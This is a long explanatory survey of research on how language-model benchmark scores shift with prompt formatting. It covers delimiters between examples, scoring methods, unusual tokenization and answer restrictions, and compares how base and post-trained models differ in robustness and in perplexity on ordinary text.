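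The table shows the results for all 30 delimiters. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday life. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
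| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The Qwen figures come from the paper's summary. The paper's full results include a lower score, 40.05 with the dollar sign, which widens Qwen's MMLU spread to 25.0.

Using a larger model did little to help. The 70B Llama answered far more questions correctly than the 8B model, but its spread was only two points smaller on MMLU and three on ARC-Challenge, and it was eleven points larger on CommonsenseQA. Adding examples did not solve the problem either. On Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' requests into categories, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and the gap persisted as the number of examples rose from two to ten.

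Often one or two delimiters account for much of the spread in scores. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the delimiters, but 65.0% with the question mark. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 33.0% with the question mark, 48.9% with the colon, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with all the others. Llama-3.1-8B instead did unusually well on MMLU with two delimiters, scoring 52.0% with the line break and 48.0% with the exclamation mark, but no more than 43.7% with any other. Benchmarks normally separate examples with line breaks, so the usual score for this model is close to the best it can get.

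A delimiter can also change which model scores higher. On MMLU, the models rank Qwen, Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B with the exclamation mark, and Gemma, Llama, Qwen with the dollar sign. When the three small models all use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma with the other five. Llama leads only if the models get different delimiters, so the full results support a narrower claim than Su and colleagues' conclusion that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead.

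### Naming the delimiter

As a simple remedy, Su and colleagues also added a line before the examples that named the separator between them, such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by" followed by the character. They left out Gemma, which has no system prompt. The table compares the results with and without this line across all 30 delimiters.

| Benchmark | Model | Average without the line | Average with it | Spread without the line | Spread with it |
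|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
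| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The average rose in all nine cases, by 14.2 points for Qwen on MMLU and by nearly 28 for the small Llama on CommonsenseQA. Su and colleagues call this a gain in robustness, but the spread narrowed in five cases and widened in the other four. Naming the delimiter is easy and usually improves the answers, but it does not reliably make the choice of delimiter less important.

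Su and colleagues recommend the line break or the exclamation mark for users who don't name the delimiter. They based this advice on the open models, and it does not carry over to GPT-4o. That model got its third-worst score with the exclamation mark and scored slightly below its average with the line break.

### What a wrong answer means

A lower score could mean that the model can no longer retrieve information it learned in training, has misidentified where one example ends and the next begins, or has given a correct answer in a form the scoring program does not recognise.

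The first possibility is the least likely, because Llama-3.1-70B evidently had the knowledge. It scored 35.0% on CommonsenseQA with the question mark and 74.9% with the exclamation mark, and adding a line that contained no information about the questions raised its average by 25.6 points.

There is better evidence that the model misreads where one example ends and the next begins. If the delimiter is a comma, the model has to work out from context that this comma, unlike any others in the prompt, separates two examples. Naming the delimiter in the prompt removes the guesswork, which would explain the higher averages.

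Su and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a dictionary task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to give the value for one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then removed parts of the input and recorded how the output changed, to measure how strongly the model relied on the correct key compared with the average of the other keys. This score was 25% higher with a line break as the delimiter than with a space. The difference is statistically very clear (t = 15.59), but it comes from one small model, one artificial task and two delimiters. It also doesn't establish whether weaker reliance on the correct key causes the errors or only accompanies them.

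*Think in Sentences* (2026), a paper about marking the ends of sentences in a prompt, offers some indirect support. Marker-like strings, such as "####" or a tag in angle brackets, were the only kind of delimiter that improved results on every task. Ordinary words such as "and" often made results worse. A boundary seems to help most when it can't be mistaken for content. But misread boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because the small Llama's spread on MMLU barely changed when the prompt named the delimiter.

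The third possibility is a scoring failure, and GPT-4o's results are the most vulnerable to it. OpenAI's service did not give Su and colleagues the probabilities they used to score the open models, so they had GPT-4o write a reply and used a text pattern to search it for a letter. They had already replaced the evaluation software's original pattern because it missed answers, but a reply that gives the right option in words, without its letter, still counts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 33% with the question mark, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Since it scored 78.6% with another delimiter, unrecognised replies are a likely cause, though accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

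Other studies have found the same scoring error. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, while the scoring program still took the first character of the reply as the answer. Accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 93.8% of the loss on average.

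*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models with five "wrappers", or sets of instructions about the form of the answer. One wrapper asked for JSON, a standard data format, and forbade Markdown formatting. Microsoft's Phi-4 still began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a Markdown code block. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. This would be a failure for a developer whose software expects plain JSON, but it does not show that Phi-4 had forgotten the answers.

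Probability scoring avoids unreadable replies, but it can also give misleading results. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge questions in twelve differently worded templates. When they took the most probable option as the answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the full replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Several templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", so the model would not write the option's letter first, and the letter's probability at that position meant little.

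Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, found the opposite for the same model, Gemma-2-9B. Its accuracy varied far more across formats when they matched its written answers against the correct ones than when they ranked the probabilities of the options. The two results are compatible because a scoring method that works with one prompt can fail with another. Seleznyov and colleagues included two worked examples that showed the form of the answer, so the probabilities were meaningful, and exact matching penalised any answer in another form.

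Better scoring does not remove the effect. Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies, and for 73% of the questions the replies to all twelve templates got the same verdict. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while the answers to individual questions change with the wording.

Hua and colleagues varied the wording and the labels of the options but not the delimiter between examples. To find out how much of the delimiter effect is real, someone would have to have the open models write full replies with each of the 30 delimiters and get a judge to read them.

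### Larger changes of layout and newer models

A message layout that helps one model can hurt its successor. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) presented the same MMLU questions in several layouts, including JSON and Markdown. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a later GPT-4 model scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.2% with Markdown.

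Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, uploaded the same records to AI services as different file types, such as plain text and CSV. The decision changed with the file type in 41% of cases. That figure overstates the effect of layout, because decisions also varied between repeated runs in 45% of cases. The services also convert each file before the model receives it, so the model may not have received the same content each time.

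More capable models seem less sensitive to formatting. Seleznyov and colleagues tested formats in the style of FormatSpread on ten tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, though, even the two large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Su and colleagues found a far larger figure for GPT-4o, 45.6 points, but the two studies changed different parts of the prompt, and the larger figure depends heavily on two delimiters.

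Size alone probably does not explain the improvement. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no consistent relation between size and spread among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The wrapper had little effect on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in Mehta's study, with an average gap of 2.4 points between the best and worst wrappers. But that is one model, and it differs from the others in training as well as size.

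Nobody appears to have repeated the 30-delimiter test on a model released in 2026. Format studies published that year mostly use models from 2024 and 2025. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tests how well models calculate the flow of electricity through a grid, includes two of the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct value in 37% to 38% of cases with each of four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format changed when the number of test cases rose from 50 to 100, but this could be chance because each case was run only once. If the results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 carry over, a stray comma should lower a current frontier model's score by a few points at most on a typical task, with occasional larger drops.

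## Does post-training make a model more or less sensitive to unusual input?

Most of the format studies described so far tested chat models without their base models, so the weaknesses they found may have existed before post-training. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to give the same unusual input to a base model and to the post-trained model made from it. Such comparisons give conflicting results. Post-trained models do far better than base models when familiar text is tokenized in an unfamiliar way. Neither is clearly better at handling typos in exam questions. Rewording a request or putting an odd restriction on the answer often affects the post-trained model more.

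### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, the word "cat" with the space before it may be a single token, while the vocabulary also contains tokens for the space, "c" and "at". A program can give the model those three tokens instead. The text is the same, but that sequence almost never appeared in the model's training data.

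Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested chat models on text cut in two such ways. Random cutting splits the usual tokens into smaller ones, with every finer cut that the vocabulary allows equally likely. Character-level cutting makes every letter, digit and punctuation mark its own token. Three chat models answered 20 benchmarks (11 multiple-choice and 9 with written answers) in each form. The table shows the average percentage of normal performance that each model kept.

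| Chat model | Random cutting | Character-level cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The averages include some large drops. OLMo's score on an easy set of school science questions fell from 85.4% to 48.4% with random cutting. All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote an answer than when they chose an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write in normal tokens, so the most recent part of the context becomes familiar again as the answer grows.

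These benchmark results cover only chat models. To compare them with base models, Zheng and colleagues gave successive versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 open-ended requests split into single characters. For the base models, they put "Question:" before each request and "Answer:" after it. They measured spelling by the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common English words, and grammar by a score that fell with each mistake a grammar checker found.

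The base models scored at most 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. When a user who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, one model's response began "I aam glade tio hear" and then became repetitive. It later mentioned guests at home, so it reflected part of the request. The post-trained versions wrote much better text, and most of the improvement was already present after SFT.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for the part of SFT that was responsible. They fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on example requests and replies, which gave it a spelling score of 0.786 on text cut into characters. They repeated the training with one change at a time:

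- They counted the prompt's tokens towards the error as well as the reply's, as in pretraining. The model still wrote coherent replies.
- They replaced the chat template with the plain labels "Question:" and "Answer:". This worked as well.
- They removed the template and joined each request directly to its reply. The spelling score fell to 0.070.
- They kept the template but discarded the requests, split each reply in two and presented the parts as a user's message and an assistant's reply. The spelling score was only 0.181.

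So the training text needs a visible boundary, and the text after the boundary has to answer the text before it instead of continuing it. The special markers are not essential, and a template alone does not help.

Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat model 92.0%. In the second test, the models had to choose which of two words was misspelled, when one was a real misspelling in normal tokens and the other was a correct word in unusual tokens. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models apparently recognise the word but treat the unusual tokens as bad spelling.

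According to Zheng and colleagues, the base model predicts more bad spelling after a misspelled prompt, since a document that starts with many mistakes usually continues with them. The post-trained model has learned that a fluent reply follows the boundary between request and reply, whatever the request looks like, so it doesn't have to copy the request's style. This explanation fits the ablations well, although they come from a single model with about a billion parameters.

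The robustness is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the random cutting in 27 languages and six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Llama had lost only 12.3% in the English tests, though on other benchmarks. Languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into many pieces suffered more. Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only unusual cuts with nearly the normal number of tokens, so longer input can't be the main reason. They tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the robustness in each language comes from SFT.

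### Rewording, layout and spelling

A model can write fluently in every case and still give a different answer each time the request changes slightly. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index for this kind of sensitivity. For one request, it is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

Here x₁ to x_N are N versions of the request with the same meaning, yⱼ is the model's reply to version j, and Lⱼ is that reply's length in tokens. Each term compares the probability of a reply given the version that produced it with its probability given another version. POSIX is the average of ψ over all requests, and it would be 0 if each reply had the same probability under every version.

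Suppose there are two versions and each reply is five tokens long. The first reply has a probability of 0.4 given its own version and 0.1 given the other, so its term is ln(4)/5, or about 0.28. The second has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so its term is ln(2)/5, or about 0.14. The sum is 0.42, and dividing by N(N − 1) = 2 gives a ψ of about 0.21.

The index doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version, with the same confidence, counts as perfectly insensitive.

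Chatterjee and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of four models. They wrote 60 variants of each request: 20 with spelling errors, 20 with a different layout and 20 paraphrases. The layouts came from the grammar of Sclar and colleagues, which changes labels and separators inside the message but not the chat template. The requests were MMLU questions and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the POSIX value for each base model, followed by that of its chat version. The mixture contains all three kinds of variant.

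| Model | MMLU, layout | MMLU, mixture | Alpaca, layout | Alpaca, paraphrase | Alpaca, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.821 → 0.444 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.271 → 0.500 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.641 → 0.650 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.239 → 0.357 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.672 → 0.886 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.295 → 0.272 |
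| OLMo 7B | 1.672 → 1.499 | 1.134 → 1.413 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.281 → 0.633 | 0.448 → 0.620 |

Chat versions were mostly less sensitive to layout, though Mistral on MMLU was a clear exception. All four chat models were more sensitive to paraphrase on the open-ended requests. On the MMLU mixture, Mistral and OLMo became more sensitive, Llama 3 hardly changed, and Llama 2 became much less sensitive. Values vary widely between requests, so small differences such as 0.641 against 0.650 are not meaningful.

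Spelling errors also affected all four chat versions more than their base models on Alpaca. Zheng and colleagues' chat models coped well with what they took for misspellings, but the two studies measured different things. If a chat model answers a misspelled request in clean prose but with different words than it would have used for the correct one, Zheng and colleagues would count that as success, while POSIX counts the shift as sensitivity even when both answers are equally good. Post-training may also concentrate probability on fewer phrasings, which would by itself increase the ratios in the formula.

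On tasks with a right answer, neither base nor post-trained models are clearly better at handling typos. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve fairly small models on exam questions with letters mistyped, doubled or removed in up to half the words. How much accuracy fell depended on the model and the benchmark. The largest loss from mistyped letters on MMLU was 10.6%, for a post-trained model, Phi-3.5-mini. Post-trained models held up better on a test of following instructions, but there the changes were new requirements, such as four answers instead of two, which are the kind of ordinary instructions post-training prepares a model for.

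The chat version of a model has usually gone through several stages of training, any of which could have changed its sensitivity to unusual input. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) criticises most earlier work for comparing different finished models instead of measuring the same model before and after a particular round of fine-tuning.

Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions in varied layouts. Llama's sensitivity to layout on MMLU fell from 1.120 to 0.229 and Mistral's from 1.222 to 0.668, both far below the values for the chat versions. On paraphrased Alpaca requests, the FLAN version of Llama had a sensitivity of 0.267, close to the base model's 0.252, while the chat version's was 0.660. The choice of fine-tuning examples therefore seems to matter a great deal,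 and training on varied layouts probably makes a model less sensitive to layout.

With ordinary training data, the outcome is often worse. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models on each of three datasets. Standard SFT, which computes the loss only on the reply's tokens, gave the lowest sensitivity (measured by POSIX) in just one of the 15 combinations. It often left a model more sensitive than its base, as happened to Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Giving the reply's tokens less weight consistently lowered the sensitivity, which suggests that training a model strongly to reproduce the example replies is part of the cause.

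### Small restrictions on the answer

The strongest evidence that post-training makes models fragile comes from requests that restrict the form of the answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." They added one of eight restrictions to each. Some banned commas, colons, semicolons or bullet points, others banned the word "the" or linking words like "however", and two combined bans.

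For each request, another language model rated two answers side by side, one written with the restriction and one without, on how comprehensive each was from 1 to 10. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings for base and chat versions of the same models.

| Model | Base, free | Base, restricted | Chat, free | Chat, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 | 5.88 (−8%) | 8.89 | 6.59 (−26%) |
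| Mistral-7B | 6.01 | 5.33 (−11%) | 8.28 | 6.84 (−17%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82 | 6.23 (+7%) | 8.97 | 4.66 (−48%) |

The chat models lost more in every family, but they also started much higher. Even with a restriction, Llama's and Mistral's chat versions got better ratings than their base models got without one. Only Qwen's fell below its base model. The judge rated each pair separately, so comparisons across pairs are rough, but they suggest that a restriction usually removes only part of what post-training added.

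A shorter answer can contain the same information, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also checked the content. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted ones. Ten people who didn't know which answers were restricted also rated those answers as less complete. Four more chat models showed the same effect, including Llama-3.3-70B, which lost more than the 8B version (35% versus 26%).

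A ban on commas is rare in practice, but similar losses occurred with instructions that companies might use. For example, when Qwen was told to start directly with the answer and not open with a phrase such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from an average of 448 words to 113.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether chat models write short answers without commas because they can't write longer ones. The models first answered ten requests freely, then rewrote their own answers under a ban on commas and a ban on "the". In a single pass, Llama's restricted answers were 49% of the normal length, Mistral's 52% and Qwen's 13%. With two passes, the figures rose to 96%, 91% and 59%.

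The models can therefore write much longer answers under these restrictions than they do when asked directly. The researchers conclude that the models fail at planning, committing early to a short kind of answer. The test was not entirely even, because the rewrite instruction explicitly asked the model to stay comprehensive. Adding that request to a single-pass prompt would show how much of the recovery came from it.

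Another possible cause is that long text without commas is so unusual that a language model gives it a very low probability and avoids it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, given the question, under the corresponding base model:

| Model | Free answer | Short restricted answer | Long rewritten answer | Rewritten ÷ free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
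| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 |

Unlikely text does not seem to be the main cause for Llama and Mistral, because their long rewritten answers do not have much higher perplexity than the free ones. Llama's base model predicted the rewritten text almost as well as the free text, with a perplexity of 2.0 instead of 1.8. Unlikely text may well contribute for Qwen, whose ratio reached 3.28 when commas were banned.

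Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues add that the short answers were no more probable than the long ones, so the models were not simply choosing the easier text. This holds for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's short answers had lower perplexity than its rewrites. The test also has a more general weakness, because the probabilities were computed with the base model while the chat model wrote the answers. A chat model trained on replies full of commas may give comma-free prose a much lower probability than its base model does.

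The researchers also fitted a linear formula to predict answer length from the chat models' internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. The formula explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length, while in base models it predicted nothing. This is limited evidence of planning, because the prompts included restricted and unrestricted versions. If a model's restricted answers are short, a formula that only detected the restriction would already predict length well.

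### Blocking the preferred words

Software can also restrict a model's wording. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) left the prompt unchanged but blocked the model's most probable tokens whenever its first choice would start a new word. If the model was about to write "total", for example, it had to continue some other way. A model that depends on a few learned phrases should do badly under this restriction.

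On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most chat models did much better than their base models. With only the top token blocked, Qwen2.5-7B's base version solved 8% of the problems it normally got right, and its chat version solved 48%. The figures were 15% and 45% for OLMo-2-7B, and 25% and 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, at 14% and 16%, whose chat version often fell into loops and never reached an answer. At 70 billion parameters, Llama's chat version again did clearly better than its base version. Base and chat models differed little on factual questions, and almost every model failed completely on programming tasks, because Python has no synonyms for required keywords.

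Qwen2.5-7B is the most fragile chat model in one study but gains a lot from post-training in the other. The results differ partly because an explanation can lose half its content, while a mathematics answer only has to end in the right number. A ban in the prompt can also change what kind of answer the model starts to write, whereas blocking tokens doesn't change the request.

The mathematics result may also depend on the prompt. Kamijo and colleagues always included two worked examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that without examples, base models beat their post-trained versions on GSM8K, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The post-trained models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included examples.

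### Which side of the turn boundary

Post-training helps most when only the writing style of the user's turn is unusual, because the reply doesn't have to match it. The fall to 0.070 without a template shows that this protection depends on a turn boundary the model learned in training. Post-training doesn't protect against unusual formatting that the model needs to understand the message's structure. The delimiters that lowered chat models' accuracy so much were also in the user's turn, but the model needed them to tell one example from the next.

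Post-training is more likely to hurt when the user asks for an unusual kind of reply. A ban on commas is easy to understand, but it rules out the kind of reply that SFT and RLHF trained the model to give. Rewording a request is an intermediate case. The reply usually stays fluent, but its content or phrasing may change more than a base model's would.

If Zheng and colleagues are right about the boundary, post-trained models should lose their advantage when the unusual tokens are in the assistant's own turn. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could do so by starting a reply in text split into single characters and letting the model finish it. The model would then have to continue its own apparent misspellings, much as a base model continues a document.

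## Does post-training make a model worse at predicting ordinary text?

Post-trained models usually predict ordinary documents worse than the base models they came from. Researchers have found this decline on encyclopedia articles, news, scientific papers, and even transcripts of conversations. For one chat model with 7 billion parameters, the decline was about three times as large as the gain from nearly doubling the model's size. Part of the decline may come from the test itself, because a raw document has no chat template and so differs from the prompts a chat model saw in post-training.

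In this kind of test, researchers measure the model's perplexity on a finished document, without having it write anything. Lower perplexity is better.

### Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, ran the first systematic test. They compared the base model Llama 2 with two RLHF versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and the base model OLMo with its own RLHF version. They used nine collections of text:

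| Kind of text | Collections |
|---|---|
| Typical pretraining text | Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers |
| Text from after the models' development | BBC news stories, newer scientific papers |
| Instructions with replies | Humpback |
| Chats | OASST1, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections |

The RLHF versions had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine datasets. The increase on web pages is expected, since RLHF pushes a model towards one kind of text. The increase on chats is harder to explain, because chats are the texts most similar to post-training data. One likely reason is that SFT normally masks the user's messages, so the model gets no practice in predicting them. RLHF also trains the model to give the replies that people rate highest, so it may assign a low probability to many of the ordinary replies that people write.

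Li and colleagues then checked whether the lost ability was easy to recover. They trained both the base and the RLHF models further on text from each collection and measured perplexity again. The RLHF models were still worse, including on chats. This shows that brief further training on the right kind of text is not enough to close the gap, though longer training might have narrowed it, and the experiment used only one training run for each case.

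### Guessing the next word

Perplexity can rise after post-training even if the model still ranks the possible next words in the same order. Suppose a base model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.3, while the chat version gives them 0.95 and 0.03. If the next word is "dog", the chat version has a much higher perplexity on that word, although both models ranked it second.

To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues used the Shannon game, which ignores probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens the model ranks above the right one. The texts came from LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model must predict the last word.

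| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.41% | 7.62 |
| 7B, RLHF | 56.70% | 9.99 |
| 70B, base | 67.60% | 6.18 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.47% | 8.64 |

The RLHF models made 31% more wrong guesses before reaching the right word at 7 billion parameters and 40% more at 70 billion, so post-training had damaged the ranking of words as well as their probabilities. The larger model's exact-match score fell by only about one point, which suggests that its first choice was usually as good as before, but that the right word ranked lower when the first choice was wrong.

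### Probability concentration

Probability concentration means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations. Li and colleagues measured it on human-written text and on each model's own output. On its own output, an RLHF model gave its most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The average for base models was well below 0.7 on both kinds of text.

A difference in per-token probability compounds over a sentence. If every token had a probability of 90%, a 20-token sentence would have a probability of about 12%. At 70% per token, it would be less than 0.1%.

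Li and colleagues also counted the tokens to which a model gave a probability above one in a hundred million, where a lower count means more certain predictions. On their own text, RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than base models, but on human text they had slightly more.

The same concentration appears when a model answers one prompt many times. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling settings so that base and RLHF models' answers were similarly varied overall. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. When the prompt asked for the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the answers contained the same long passages in the same order. Base models did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that any model trained to write long, coherent answers must become somewhat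 worse at predicting arbitrary text.

The concentration of probability also affects factual answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave confident wrong answers to only 38 to 104 of them. They mostly gave their other wrong answers low probabilities, correctly reflecting that they did not know. Post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more. These errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between ten and ten thousand views a month.

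### Random numbers

Asking for a random number is a simple test of concentration, because the correct probabilities are known exactly. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They compared Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's own chat versions and with three versions from the Tülu 3 recipe. One had only SFT, one had direct preference optimization (DPO), and one had the full recipe. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Each model received the request in its own prompt format.

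All the models favoured 7, which people also tend to pick. The base models did so only slightly, whereas Meta's chat versions answered 7 most of the time. The researchers measured the distance from an even distribution with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is how often the model gave number i and Eᵢ is how often an even distribution would give it. The post-trained models' values were roughly ten or more times those of the base models. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted the sampling temperature, which controls how freely the software picks less probable tokens.

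West and Potts also asked the models for sequences of ten random numbers and had them play games that reward unpredictability. In hide-and-seek, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. The score was the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would get 71.4.

| Llama 3.1 version | χ² of sequences, 8B | χ² of sequences, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
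|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 52.3 | 21.8 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 115.1 | 43.6 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

At 70 billion parameters, the three Tülu versions spread their numbers more evenly over a sequence than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats. The base models' sequences also most often contained three, while those from every post-trained model most often contained none.

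The hide-and-seek results are clearer, since the base model won by more than 40 points at both sizes. The SFT-only version was usually closest to the base model, so the later stages of post-training probably added much of the concentration. Random numbers and hiding places are a very narrow kind of text, but predicting a document also requires spreading probability over several reasonable continuations.

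### Which words become harder to predict

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, looked at individual words to find out where two models differ. Their texts contained about 80 million words from web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. They first measured perplexity per word:

| Model | Perplexity per word | Difference from the 7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 9.856 | |
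| Llama 2 7B, chat | 13.911 | +4.055 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 8.773 | −1.083 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 9.803 | |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 12.762 | +2.959 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 8.756 | −1.047 |

The typical probability a model gives the correct word is 1 divided by its perplexity. After post-training, this probability fell from about 10% to 7% for Llama and from about 10% to 8% for OLMo. On the logarithmic scale used in training, Llama's drop was three times the gain from moving to the 13B base model, and OLMo's was more than twice that gain.

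Tjuatja and Neubig then represented each word by a list of numbers describing its context and by the probabilities the two models gave it. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, sorted the words into groups with similar contexts and similar differences in probability. The researchers kept only groups in which one model was clearly and consistently better. Another language model described each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor descriptions.

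Llama's chat version did better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished it from the base version. It was better at some features of storytelling, web markup and certain grammatical constructions, while the base version was better at archival formatting and at naming the source of a text. The DPO version of OLMo was better at completing set phrases such as "have a word with", while OLMo's base model was better at particular names and at words such as "genus" in descriptions of fish.

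These results are compatible with the chat version's much higher perplexity, because a count of groups doesn't account for how many words each group covers, and the method leaves out small losses spread over many unrelated words. A model that concentrates its probability on a few continuations will do better where the text has one obvious continuation, as in a set phrase, and worse almost everywhere else. Tjuatja and Neubig did not test this explanation, but it fits the measurements of concentration.

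### Newer models

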